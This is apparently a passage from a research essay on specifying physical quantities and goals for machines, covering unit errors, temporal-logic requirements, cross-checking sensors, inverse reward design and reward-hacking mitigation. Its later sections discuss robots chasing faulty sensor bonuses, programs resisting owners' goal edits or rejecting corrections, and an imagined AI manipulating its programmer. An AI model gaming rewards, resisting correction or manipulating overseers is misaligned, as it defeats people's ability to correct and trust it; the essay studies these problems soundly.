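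In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 vision-language models on the size, speed and acceleration of moving objects. A video shows distances only in pixels, so each question supplied one real quantity to set the scale. For example, if a ball 0.2 metres wide spans 40 pixels, each pixel is 5 mm, and a speed of 300 pixels per second is 1.5 metres per second.

The best model, ChatGPT-5.1, scored 53.1 out of 100, and people judging by eye scored 55.6. Each answer's score is the percentage of ten error tolerances it meets, which range from 90% of the true value down to 5%, so a model whose answers were always wrong by 45% would score 50. Newer models may do better, but in late 2025 none could have enforced a limit of two metres per second with any precision.

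The team also tested whether the models were measuring from the video. On a smaller set of questions, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 56.1 with the video and 39.0 without it. Li and colleagues describe such losses as modest for most models. A 17-point loss is considerable, but a score of 39 without the video means much of the performance came from knowing how fast things usually move.

They then multiplied the supplied quantity by factors between 0.001 and 700. If the ball is 2 metres wide instead of 0.2, the same video shows it moving at 15 metres per second. The models' answers tended to stay near ordinary speeds, and ChatGPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4. If such a model supplied the reward, "speed" in the instruction would still refer to the ball's speed, but the robot would train on a number that depended heavily on how fast balls usually go. For these videos, a program could calculate the speed directly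 by tracking the ball's pixels and applying the supplied scale.

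## Specifying a quantity so that failures can be detected

A program that calculates a ball's speed from its pixels will be wrong by a factor of 2.54 if someone enters the ball's width in inches instead of centimetres. The output still looks like an ordinary speed, so nobody has a reason to doubt it. Engineers can make many such failures visible by recording more than the quantity's name and a number.

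### Units, dimensions and frames

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 through a mistake of this kind. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft occasionally fired its thrusters on the way to Mars to slow its flywheels. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software treated the numbers as newton seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 10 pound-force seconds would change the speed of a 629 kg spacecraft by about 7 centimetres per second, but the navigators would have recorded 1.6. Such errors added up over nine months. The team had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars, but later calculations put the true figure at 57 km. The orbiter could not have survived below 80 km.

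This was an error in the value rather than a reference failure, because a written specification required newton seconds. Without that document, "an impulse of 10" could have referred to either of two quantities.

*A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (McKeever, 2022) explains how to check a program's quantities before it runs. Each quantity carries a list of exponents, one for each base quantity. With only length, mass and time, force is $(1, 1, -2)$ and a duration is $(0, 0, 1)$. The checker allows addition only when the lists match. When the program multiplies two quantities, the checker adds their exponents, so impulse, which is force times duration, is $(1, 1, -1)$. Pound-force seconds and newton seconds both have these exponents, so a check of dimensions alone would have passed the orbiter's data. The checker also needs the unit, which has to stay with the number when one program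 writes a file and another reads it.

Some quantities share a unit as well. A force of 50 newtons on the end of a 0.2-metre spanner, at right angles to it, produces a torque of 10 newton metres. Lifting a 50-newton weight by 0.2 metres takes 10 joules of energy. Both have dimensions $(2, 1, -2)$, so a dimension check would let a program add them, although the sum has no physical meaning. McKeever therefore gives quantities names and forbids adding a torque to an energy. However, multiplication removes the name, and a program can still add an unnamed value to a named one, so McKeever wants programmers to put multiplications inside functions that declare which quantity they return. Names could also separate proper mass from relativistic mass, but only once somebody knows that they are different quantities.

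Velocities need a further label for what they are relative to. The ferry's speed through the water and its speed over the ground have the same dimension and unit, and the company has a good reason to combine them with the current. The labels have to link up:

$$v_{\text{boat/ground}} = v_{\text{boat/water}} + v_{\text{water/ground}}$$

A label of this kind would have made the programmers of the diving robot write down whether "forward" meant along the robot's own axis or along the ground.

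Programmers often find unit checkers inconvenient, according to interviews that McKeever cites. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) describes a tool that lets scientists gradually add units to existing Fortran programs. The tool found bugs and unit conversions that nobody had documented.

Language models also make unit errors like the orbiter's. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), models wrote scripts for a molecular simulator in a mode that takes velocities in ångströms per picosecond. They frequently gave a projectile's velocity as 2000, apparently using metres per second. One ångström per picosecond is 100 metres per second, so the simulated projectile would travel at 200 kilometres per second instead of 2. Automatic checks help, especially with weaker models. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a checker looked up the dimensions of each quantity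 and gave the model one chance to revise its answer. The revision raised success rates by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini but by only 2 for GPT-5 mini.

### Goals as formulas over signals

A goal about a quantity must also specify times. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, argue that physical goals always need error bounds and a deadline. Such goals also need a holding time, because a machine must hold any state at least long enough to detect it. Engineers can express all of this in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measurements that change over time.

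Suppose an engineer wants a small test chamber to "reach 19–21 °C within 60 seconds and stay there". The phrase "stay there" doesn't say for how long, so she has to decide, and she chooses 60 seconds:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\,(19 \leq T \leq 21)$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in this interval" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every time in this interval". The chamber must therefore enter the band within the first 60 seconds and stay in it for the next 60.

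Each formula has a robustness score, which measures how far the signal is from the border between meeting and missing the goal. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives the usual rules. The score of a simple comparison is the margin by which it holds. "And" and "always" take the lowest score among their parts, and "or" and "at some time" take the highest. A positive score means the signal meets the goal. The score for the temperature band is the smaller of $T - 19$ and $21 - T$.

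| Time (s) | Reading (°C) | Margin (°C) | Lowest margin from then until 60 s later (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 20 | 18.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 40 | 19.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 20.4 | 0.6 | – |
| 100 | 20.6 | 0.4 | – |
| 120 | 20.3 | 0.7 | – |

The score is the highest number in the last column, 0.4 °C. The chamber met the goal and would have met it even if every reading had been wrong by just under 0.4 °C. The engineer can therefore compare the score directly with her sensor's uncertainty.

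The holding time can change the verdict. If the next reading, at 140 seconds, is 21.5 °C, the score stays at 0.4 °C for a holding time of 60 seconds but falls to −0.5 °C for one of 100 seconds. If the goal has no end time, no finite series of readings can confirm success. RTAMT, a program that calculates these scores while a robot runs, accepts only goals with a time limit. Ničković and Yamaguchi explain in *RTAMT* (2020) that the program postpones each verdict until all the relevant readings have arrived, which takes 120 seconds in this case.

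Scores can mislead when a formula mixes quantities. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that each margin carries a unit, so comparing margins in different units has no physical meaning. Suppose the temperature margin is 0.4 °C and the humidity margin is 0.5 percentage points, so temperature has the lower score. In Fahrenheit, the temperature margin is 0.72 degrees, and humidity has the lower score. Changing the unit doesn't affect whether the goal is met, but a machine that tries to raise the score would work on humidity instead of temperature. Chalupa and colleagues recommend dividing each margin by a known operating range before comparing them.

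A formula also cannot correct a faulty signal. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) treats the choice of signals as part of the formula. In RTAMT, the engineer links $T$ to a named stream of messages, and the monitor uses whatever numbers arrive. If a lamp warms the chamber's sensor by 3 °C, the air is 3 °C colder than every reading in the table. The score is still 0.4 °C, but the same formula applied to the actual air temperature would give −2.2 °C.

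### Formulas written by language models

Few engineers can write such formulas, so researchers have built systems that translate ordinary sentences into them. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that calls ordinary programs for the arithmetic, such as converting "half an hour" to 1,800 seconds and 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. On about 200 requirements written by people, the system produced the right formula 54% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 53% of the time. The general-purpose models often made conversion mistakes or chose the wrong signal. ReasonSTL mainly had trouble with ambiguous events. For example, "when the temperature rises above 21 °C" could refer to the moment of crossing or to the whole time above 21 °C. These readings differ if the room starts at 22 °C, because the temperature is already above 21 °C without having crossed it.

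Guaranteeing that a formula is well-formed is easier than guaranteeing that it matches what the user meant. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces free text generation with multiple-choice questions, so every answer yields a well-formed formula, but it notes that the formula may still differ from what the user meant. The formulas also use labels such as "at street 5", and somebody has to define separately which positions count as street 5.

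Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, tried to withhold doubtful translations instead. Their system translates each formula back into English and compares it with the original instruction. It also repeats the translation five times to see whether the results agree. GPT-5.2, which wrote the formulas, got 48% of them wrong. Even when all its attempts at a signal temporal logic formula agreed, 37.5% were wrong. The team set a limit under which at most 10% of all instructions could lead to an accepted but incorrect formula. Under that limit, the system accepted about 35% of translations into signal temporal logic, so up to 29% of the accepted ones could be wrong. Improving the system cannot remove some of the remaining errors, because the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting formulas.

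*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulation code. The method reconstructs the equations that the code would solve and compares them with a written list of the intended equations, boundary conditions and starting conditions. When three language models repaired their code using only error messages, 39–40% of the 220 test cases ran but had the wrong physics. Feedback from the comparison reduced this to 28–31%. In use, however, a language model also extracts the list from the user's request, and if it misreads the request, the code can match the list and still be wrong.

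### Independent measurement

Two results can confirm each other only if they don't share a mistake. Navigators calculated the orbiter's path from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, from its distance, and from both. The Doppler-only results consistently put the path closer to Mars, but nobody resolved the disagreement. All these calculations depended on the same faulty thruster data. The thrusters also pushed mostly at right angles to the line of sight, but Doppler shift measures only motion along that line.

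A better comparison was available, because the spacecraft calculated its own velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA's board thought an early comparison might have exposed the unit error. The comparison probably would not have exposed an error in the manufacturer's thruster figures, because both calculations seem to have used them.

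The team also had no rule for acting on a disagreement. About an hour before arrival, the estimated altitude had fallen to as low as 110 km. An emergency manoeuvre could have raised the spacecraft, but the team had not completed the tests and procedures for one. A statement in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* attributed the loss to the failure to detect the error, not to the error itself.

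To measure a room's temperature, an engineer could combine a platinum sensor, whose electrical resistance rises with temperature, with a device that times pulses of sound. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in dry air at 20 °C and about 0.6 metres per second faster for each extra degree. Over a 2-metre path, one degree changes the travel time by about 10 microseconds. Sunlight that heats the platinum barely affects the sound. A draught along the path changes the sound's travel time, but the effect cancels if the device sends pulses both ways and averages the two speeds. A rise in humidity from 30% to 70% makes the air seem almost 1 °C warmer unless the device corrects for it.

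The engineer then has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. If the instruments have typical errors (standard deviations) of 0.2 and 0.3 °C, and the errors are independent, their difference has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.36\,^\circ\text{C}$$

A limit of 1.1 °C is about three times this, but with one check per minute and normally distributed errors, it would still cause about three false alarms a day. She can avoid nearly all of them by stopping the heater only when the disagreement lasts five minutes, provided the errors vary from minute to minute. Two instruments can't show which of them is wrong, so the machine shouldn't pick one and continue.

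Faults with a shared cause greatly weaken this protection. Suppose each instrument is faulty on one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both are faulty on one day in a million. If one fault in 20 comes from a cause that affects both, such as a shared power supply, both are faulty on about one day in 20,000. A faulty reference thermometer could also give both instruments the same error during calibration. The machine itself can cause a shared error if it learns that warming the air around both instruments is easier than warming the room. Thórisson and colleagues treat sensors as physical objects in the world, so an agent may be able to act on them as it does on other objects.

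Language models that check formulas have the same problem. Wang and colleagues used model-based judges to spot wrong formulas in signal temporal logic. Averaging three judges raised the AUROC from about 0.63 to only 0.66, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Combining back-translation with repeated sampling, a different kind of evidence, raised it to 0.71.

### Checking assumptions while the machine runs

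Instruments can also agree on a number when the quantity has no single value. If half of a room is at 18 °C and the other half at 22 °C, two instruments in the warmer half will both read 22 °C. The engineer therefore needs to check the assumptions behind "the temperature of the room" as well as the readings. She can place several sensors around the room and require similar readings from all of them. Bora's rule that a foot counts as lifted only if it barely presses on the ground was a check of this kind.

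Ničković and Yamaguchi describe using such checks in a robot, which switches to a safe fallback when a monitor detects a violation. The checks can be fast. In their tests, one update of a formula covering a million time steps took 46 milliseconds.

If the engineer writes the assumption into the goal as a condition, the machine may be able to satisfy the goal by making the assumption false. For example, a machine that can open the window could satisfy "If the window is closed, keep the room at 19–21 °C" at any temperature. RTAMT can measure whether the inputs alone already satisfy a formula, which would expose this problem if the engineer had listed the window as an input. She could also write the closed window as a separate condition and state what the machine must do when the window is open.

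These checks cover only the assumptions somebody has thought of. More thermometers on the surface of Purcell and Pound's crystal, for example, would not have revealed the negative temperature of its nuclear spins.

### A specification for a reading room

A library's owner could combine these methods in a specification like the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The air between 0.5 and 1.5 m above the floor, at least 0.5 m from walls, windows and heaters |
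| Quantity | The thermodynamic temperature of that air, averaged over the space and over one minute, in °C |
| Requirement | Reach 19–21 °C within 30 minutes of switching on, and stay there until closing time |
| Conditions | Door and windows closed; humidity 30–70%; platinum sensors within 1 °C of one another |
| Procedure | Average three shielded platinum sensors in different parts of the room; compare the result with two-way sound pulses, corrected for humidity |
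| Valid range | 5–35 °C |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 0.2 °C for the platinum average and 0.3 °C for the sound measurement |
| Action outside the range or conditions, or if the methods differ by more than 1.1 °C for five minutes | Set the heater to a fixed low level, record the readings and call the caretaker |

The controller should target a platinum average between 19.4 and 20.6 °C. This range allows for an error of two standard deviations, which makes it fairly certain that the air is between 19 and 21 °C.

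The next table shows how the specification copes with several disturbances.

| Disturbance | What the instruments register | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight warms one platinum sensor by 3 °C | The platinum sensors differ by 3 °C | Stop |
| Sunlight warms all three by 3 °C | The platinum average is 3 °C above the sound measurement | Stop |
| A heater warms only the air around the instruments | Nothing unusual | Missed |
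| A draught cools the air at one sensor by 4 °C | The platinum sensors differ by 4 °C | Stop |
| A fan blows air at 20 °C across the readers | Nothing unusual | Missed |
| Physicists revise their theory of heat | Nothing unusual | Depends on the revision |

The comparison doesn't detect the local heater because both methods measure the same pocket of warm air. The specification still refers to the air in the whole zone, so the controller has violated it even though no alarm sounds. The caretaker could catch this by using a portable thermometer at places and times the controller can't predict.

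The fan shows that the goal was misspecified, since the owner wanted readers to be comfortable and moving air feels colder than still air. She can add a limit on air speed without buying another instrument, because the difference between the travel times of the two sound pulses gives the air speed along their path.

The monitor can't detect a revision to physical theory, because the revision doesn't change any readings. Suppose the new theory divides temperature into two quantities that differ by less than 0.01 °C in ordinary air between 5 and 35 °C. "Temperature" then has two candidate referents, but the choice between them doesn't affect the room, and the valid range stops the controller from operating in conditions where the choice might matter.

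A theory according to which the quantity does not exist is harder to handle. Suppose an owner in 1780 had written a simpler specification, with "the density of free caloric in the air" as the quantity and reading one thermometer as the procedure. The quantity entry refers to nothing, but the procedure still works, so the controller should follow the procedure and ignore the quantity entry. When sunlight warms the sensors, the procedure gives the wrong temperature, so the controller should follow the quantity entry and ignore the procedure. No fixed order of priority between the two entries handles both cases. The owner would have to add an entry stating the goal's purpose, such as keeping readers comfortable or keeping old paper from decaying.

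## Acting when it is uncertain which quantity is meant

A monitor that detects a lapsed definition can turn a heater down and call the caretaker. If nobody answers, or if stopping is dangerous, the machine has to act without knowing what its goal refers to. It can still treat the goal's wording as evidence of what the person who wrote it wanted.

### A goal that can be mistaken

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called this approach "external reference semantics". It treats the stated goal as a set of hypotheses, each with a probability, about something outside the program, so the goal as stated can be wrong. Yudkowsky was concerned with "Friendliness", his word for behaviour that benefits people, but the design works the same way for a temperature. A program with a goal file could have any of the following goals.

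- *Whatever the file contains.* The program can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- *What the file describes.* The program gains nothing by editing the file, but it has a reason to stop its owner from editing it too.
- *The outside thing that the description approximates.* Editing the file doesn't change that thing, and a correction from the owner is information about it.

Yudkowsky explained the resistance in the middle case by comparing how many goals the program expects to achieve. A program that is certain of its three goals predicts that it will achieve all three if it keeps them, but only two if the programmers delete one. It prevents the deletion because achieving only two is worse by its current goals. A program that is uncertain whether its third goal is a mistake does not have this reason to prevent the deletion.

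### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. They assumed that a designer writes a reward with particular surroundings in mind, and that she is fairly good at choosing one that works there. The reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ lists measured features, such as time spent on grass, and $w$ gives their weights. If $w^*$ is what she truly wants and $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she designed for, the probability that she writes the weights $\tilde{w}$ is

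$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

The expectation is over what a robot trained on $\tilde{w}$ would do in $\tilde{M}$, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. With $\beta = 1$, she is about seven times as likely to write one reward as another if the first leads to behaviour worth two points more to her. The robot then uses Bayes's rule to infer, from the reward she wrote, which rewards she may have wanted.

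The ferry company wrote "ten knots" for a still lake, where speed through the water and speed over the ground are equal on every crossing. Both quantities explain the instruction equally well, so the calculation leaves the robot's probabilities for the two unchanged. This is the right result, because the evidence doesn't settle which quantity the company meant. But the probabilities would also stay unchanged if the company had deliberately written "over the ground" with rivers in mind, because the calculation depends only on how a reward makes the robot behave in the design environment, not on the wording of the instruction.

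Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps of dirt, grass and a target. The test maps also contained lava, which the designer had not considered and which covered 5% of the squares. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in the design environment, but one gave lava the same reading as grass and the other gave it the same reading as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava, while one that used inverse reward design accounted for the possibility that either sensor was the one that mattered and went to a target on which both agreed.

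The method did less well when the designer defined her reward on the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, since the classifier had to label lava as one of those. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the physicist of 1850 could not have put relativistic mass on such a list.

Later work changed what the robot treats as evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot treats them as independent evidence about one true reward. This would help the ferry company, because an instruction written for the river would distinguish the two speeds. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that a designer may want a reward she cannot write. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes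 a version that asks the user about states where the robot is very uncertain.

Researchers still assume a hidden true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats it as a random quantity and assumes that the written reward gives no information about the agent's actual environment beyond what the true reward gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does not try to infer the true reward, and instead reduces the written one wherever both the models and the people are uncertain. That seems useful when the uncertainty is recognized, but less so in a case like the ferry company's, where the company was confident about "ten knots".

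### Two speeds and three actions

Once a machine has a list of candidate quantities, it needs a rule for choosing an action. Suppose the ferry faces a current of four knots. The company may have meant speed through the water, to protect the banks from the boat's wash, or speed over the ground, to keep the timetable. The table gives invented scores, with staying at the pier as zero and both readings equally likely.

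| Action | Score if through the water | Score if over the ground | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at 14 knots through the water | −4 | 12 | 4 | −4 |
| Run at 10 knots through the water | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Stay at the pier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ferry that maximises the average over the two readings of its goal runs at 14 knots, while one that maximises the worst case runs at 10. A ferry that acts only when the same action is best under both readings stays at the pier.

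Averaging is too risky here if the damage to the banks is serious, because a large gain on one reading outweighs harm on the other. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, planning for the expected reward is the same as planning for a single average reward, so the uncertainty no longer makes the machine cautious. The result also depends on how the scores for the two readings are scaled relative to each other, which nobody chose. Doubling every score in the "through the water" column doesn't change which speed is best on that reading, but it changes the averages to 2 and 5, and the ferry slows to 10 knots.

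The equal weights also have the same problem as the fractions in de Blanc's corridor. If "ten knots" referred partly to each speed, in Field's sense, the weights are not probabilities of any fact, and no observation of the river could correct them. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning about goals with adjustable strengths: "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one."

A defender of averaging can reply that the probability is about what the company would decide if asked. There may well be a fact about that, though it could depend on who asks and how. But what the company would now choose is a different question from what the instruction meant.

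The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, which makes it better suited to partial reference but can also lead to too much caution. Even if the company were 99% likely to have meant speed over the ground, the ferry would still run at 10 knots and miss its timetable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as the lava.

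The rule can become too bold if we change the zero point of the scores. If we measure the "over the ground" column from a punctual crossing instead of from the pier, its scores become 0, −10 and −12, with the same differences as before. The worst cases are now −4, −10 and −12, so the ferry runs at 14 knots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem and tried several reference points. The average behaviour in the design environment worked best in their test, but they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

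Requiring both readings to recommend the same action is too restrictive in this example, since running at 10 knots is better than staying put on both. A more sensible requirement is that the action be better than a safe fallback on every reading. The worst-case rule enforces this when the pier is the zero point for both columns. The fallback must itself be acceptable on every reading, and an aircraft short of fuel has no such fallback. Requiring agreement can also allow too much if the list of readings is incomplete. In 1850, every known definition of mass would have permitted the same action, including one that a later definition would forbid.

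### When to ask

Arbital's advice to ask the programmers applies especially when the candidate quantities call for different strategies, as they do here. Without an answer, the ferry's best average score is 4. With a perfectly reliable answer, it would score 4 when the company meant speed through the water and 12 when it meant speed over the ground. The average would then be 8, so the answer is worth 4 points.

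Yudkowsky supposed that an AI chooses correctly 90% of the time if it asks and 50% if it doesn't. An answer that is right 90% of the time raises the ferry's average by 3.1 points, to 7.1. If the delay from calling the office loses the ferry one point, it should still call. If the company were 99% likely to have meant speed over the ground, even a perfect answer would add only 0.08 points. On a still lake an answer would add nothing, however uncertain the ferry was, because the best action is the same under both readings.

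These calculations use averages, so they have the same problem of what the weights mean. But asking the company works even if there was no earlier fact about what the instruction meant, because the company's reply can settle what it will mean from then on. The ferry needs probabilities only to decide whether to call.

Anyone asked which quantity is meant must understand the choice. Yudkowsky gave an example in which an AI is 90% sure that an action is acceptable. If the programmers approve, it becomes 99.86% sure. If they say nothing, it becomes 95.24% sure, because they usually speak up about bad actions. Their silence is evidence only if they would notice the problem. A manager who has never seen a tidal river would say nothing about either speed, and the physicist of 1850 would have to learn relativity before he could choose between two masses.

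The machine can also trust the answers only up to a point. A young AI believes that its programmers are reliable partly because they told it so, but unreliable programmers would have told it the same. Yudkowsky concluded that if the AI finds independent grounds for a 0.2% chance that they are unreliable, nothing they say can raise its confidence in them above 99.8%.

The machine also has to keep track of whom "the programmers" refers to. Arbital describes a machine whose goal defines programmers as made of carbon atoms, but which then finds only quantum fields. Relearning the concept from percepts, as the commenter on the diamond problem proposed, should be enough for ordinary changes of theory, but it doesn't resolve any ambiguity in the original examples. If the machine learned "programmer" from messages typed at one keyboard, the examples fit the people who built it, whoever has the password,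 and anyone sitting at that desk. These may be the same people until an employee leaves or somebody steals the password. Such cases are easier to settle than the meaning of "carbon". The company can settle most of them in advance by naming an office and saying who may speak for it.

### Can labelled examples teach a cautious translator?

Since asking takes time, designers want a machine to answer many of these questions itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a network that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras, so the designers want answers about the world based on the network's internal information, not on the predicted pictures. People can label correct answers only for cases they understand.

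A forum post, *implications of automated ontology identification*, asks whether such labels could train a translator that errs only on the safe side. For a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", the translator must never answer yes when the truth is no, and it must correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the labelled set. The post argues that these modest demands have implausible consequences.

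1. Designers train a translator on the easy cases, and it correctly answers yes in at least one new case.
2. The new answer is guaranteed to be right, so they can add it to the labelled cases.
3. They train another network and translator on the larger set, and repeat.
4. If they can always find a network that computes something useful for the next step, the process can stop only when the translator answers every case correctly.
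5. Some of those cases require people to decide how to extend a concept, which depends on what they value, and the original labels contained no information about that.

The post's discussion describes a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to its molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. A translator that had learned to ignore changes of position in both cases would still need to know that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond, which it couldn't determine from the geometry.

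The post admits that its argument is not a proof, and commenters objected to several steps. One said that repeated training cannot create information that the original labels lacked. The reply agreed but said the open question is how much information the labels contain. Another commenter pointed out that the training could go on forever and add almost no information. For example, an essay classifier could keep accepting the same essays with more blank spaces at the end.

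The guarantee also has to be perfect. A translator that is wrong once in 1,024 additions will make about 500 mistakes in half a million additions, and each mistake becomes a label for the next round. The reply suggested combining translators that use different sensors, so that they would rarely be wrong together. A commenter answered that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent, a problem the Mars orbiter's navigators had faced.

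The objection most relevant to reference was that two situations can fit all the same labels and still require different answers in a new case. A translator cannot safely answer yes in that case. If the ferry company labels a thousand lake crossings as "ten knots" or "not ten knots", the labels fit both speed through the water and speed over the ground. On the river, the translator can safely answer yes only when both speeds are ten knots, which never happens against a current. It can still answer yes on another still lake, so it generalises only a little.

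One commenter proposed using such a translator as it is. It would answer in clear cases and mark the rest as ambiguous, and a planner would choose plans that lead to clear cases. This is probably the best use of a finite set of labels, and it doesn't require anyone to define the concept for every case. But the translator has to detect which cases are ambiguous, and a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have labelled the dog healthy rather than ambiguous.

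### Robots with malfunctioning sensors

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, had learning agents judge new rewards by what they had already learned. Each agent starts with experience in which the reward is not misleading, and uses it to train a reward model to predict later rewards. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains with the new experience and the other without it. The agent then scores both resulting policies with its current estimates. If $\hat{J}$ is that score, $\tilde{\pi}^+$ the policy trained with the experience and $\tilde{\pi}^0$ the policy trained without it, the agent keeps the experience only if

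$$\hat{J}(\tilde{\pi}^+) \geq \hat{J}(\tilde{\pi}^0)$$

If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, the agent rejects any experience that would make the first policy worse than the second by more than $2\epsilon$. The factor of two allows for one score being too high and the other too low.

The team tested the method on three simulated robots. A four-legged robot received a large bonus when it moved fast and hit the ground hard, to imitate an accelerometer that overestimates speed under heavy impacts. A two-legged runner received a bonus when it ran fast with its front close to the ground, where a real optical speed sensor would fail. A robot arm could earn 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps, as if pressing a hidden button. The team excluded the bonuses when it measured true performance.

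Ordinary learners pursued the bonuses. On average over ten runs per task, agents with the new check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

In a simpler method, the team froze the reward model after the early experience and let the robots learn from its predictions, without the check that compares two futures. This also matched training on the true reward on all three robots. So the robot results mostly support learning the reward from clean early data, and give little evidence that the check is needed. The check did help in a grid game where a supervisor was present only half the time. It prevented the large drop in true performance that occurred with the frozen model alone.

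The early data serve the same role as the sample in Kripke's account of gold. The robots' random movement almost never triggered the bonuses, so the early rewards tracked what the team wanted. In another grid game, the method did no better than an ordinary learner when it had no early training. The team also used the simulator's true physics to score the policies in nearly all its tests. In a game about watering tomatoes, where a bucket made every square look watered, the check worked only with a model of the world that did not treat them all as watered.

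The method cannot detect an ambiguity that doesn't show up in the early data. A ferry trained on a lake would have a reward model that fits both speeds, and the model's predictions on the river would depend on arbitrary details of training. Opryshko and colleagues make a similar point about a racing game in which the reward for collecting boosts was wrong from the start. A model that has learned to give boosts a high reward would also give a high reward to collecting more of them.

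### Wanting a quantity and wanting what the designers meant

The robots' check also makes early mistakes harder to correct. If the engineers change the reward after discovering that they rewarded the wrong speed, the new rewards will differ from the model's estimates. Policies trained on the new rewards may score worse by the old estimates, and the agent would then reject the correction as it rejects a faulty sensor. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences. An agent built to Yudkowsky's design would accept the change, because it treats the old reward as a hypothesis.

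Philosophers describe a related distinction with the terms "de re" (about the thing) and "de dicto" (about what is said). A library controller's goal might be to keep the air at a thermodynamic temperature of 20 °C, or to provide whatever the owner meant by "20 °C". Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the owner explains that she wanted readers to be comfortable and had forgotten about draughts. A controller with the first goal then carries on as before, while one with the second starts to account for moving air. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* adds that values copied from people to machines can contain self-references. A caretaker's wish to keep "my room" warm, copied word for word, might come to refer to the cabinet that houses the controller.

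An agent that wants what its designers meant may have an incentive to manipulate them. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogues, an AI decides that its real goal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and plans to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied. Arbital's research outline suggests that the agent should treat the referent of its goal as a historical fact, which it cannot change. This removes the incentive, provided that past events determined what the goal refers to.

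The ferry's original instruction didn't settle which speed was meant, so somebody at the company has to make a new decision. A machine that acts on new decisions can gain by influencing them. The company could limit the damage by restricting later decisions to readings that the original instruction left open. The ferry might then persuade the manager to pick the easier of the two speeds, but it couldn't persuade her that "ten knots" had meant staying at the pier.
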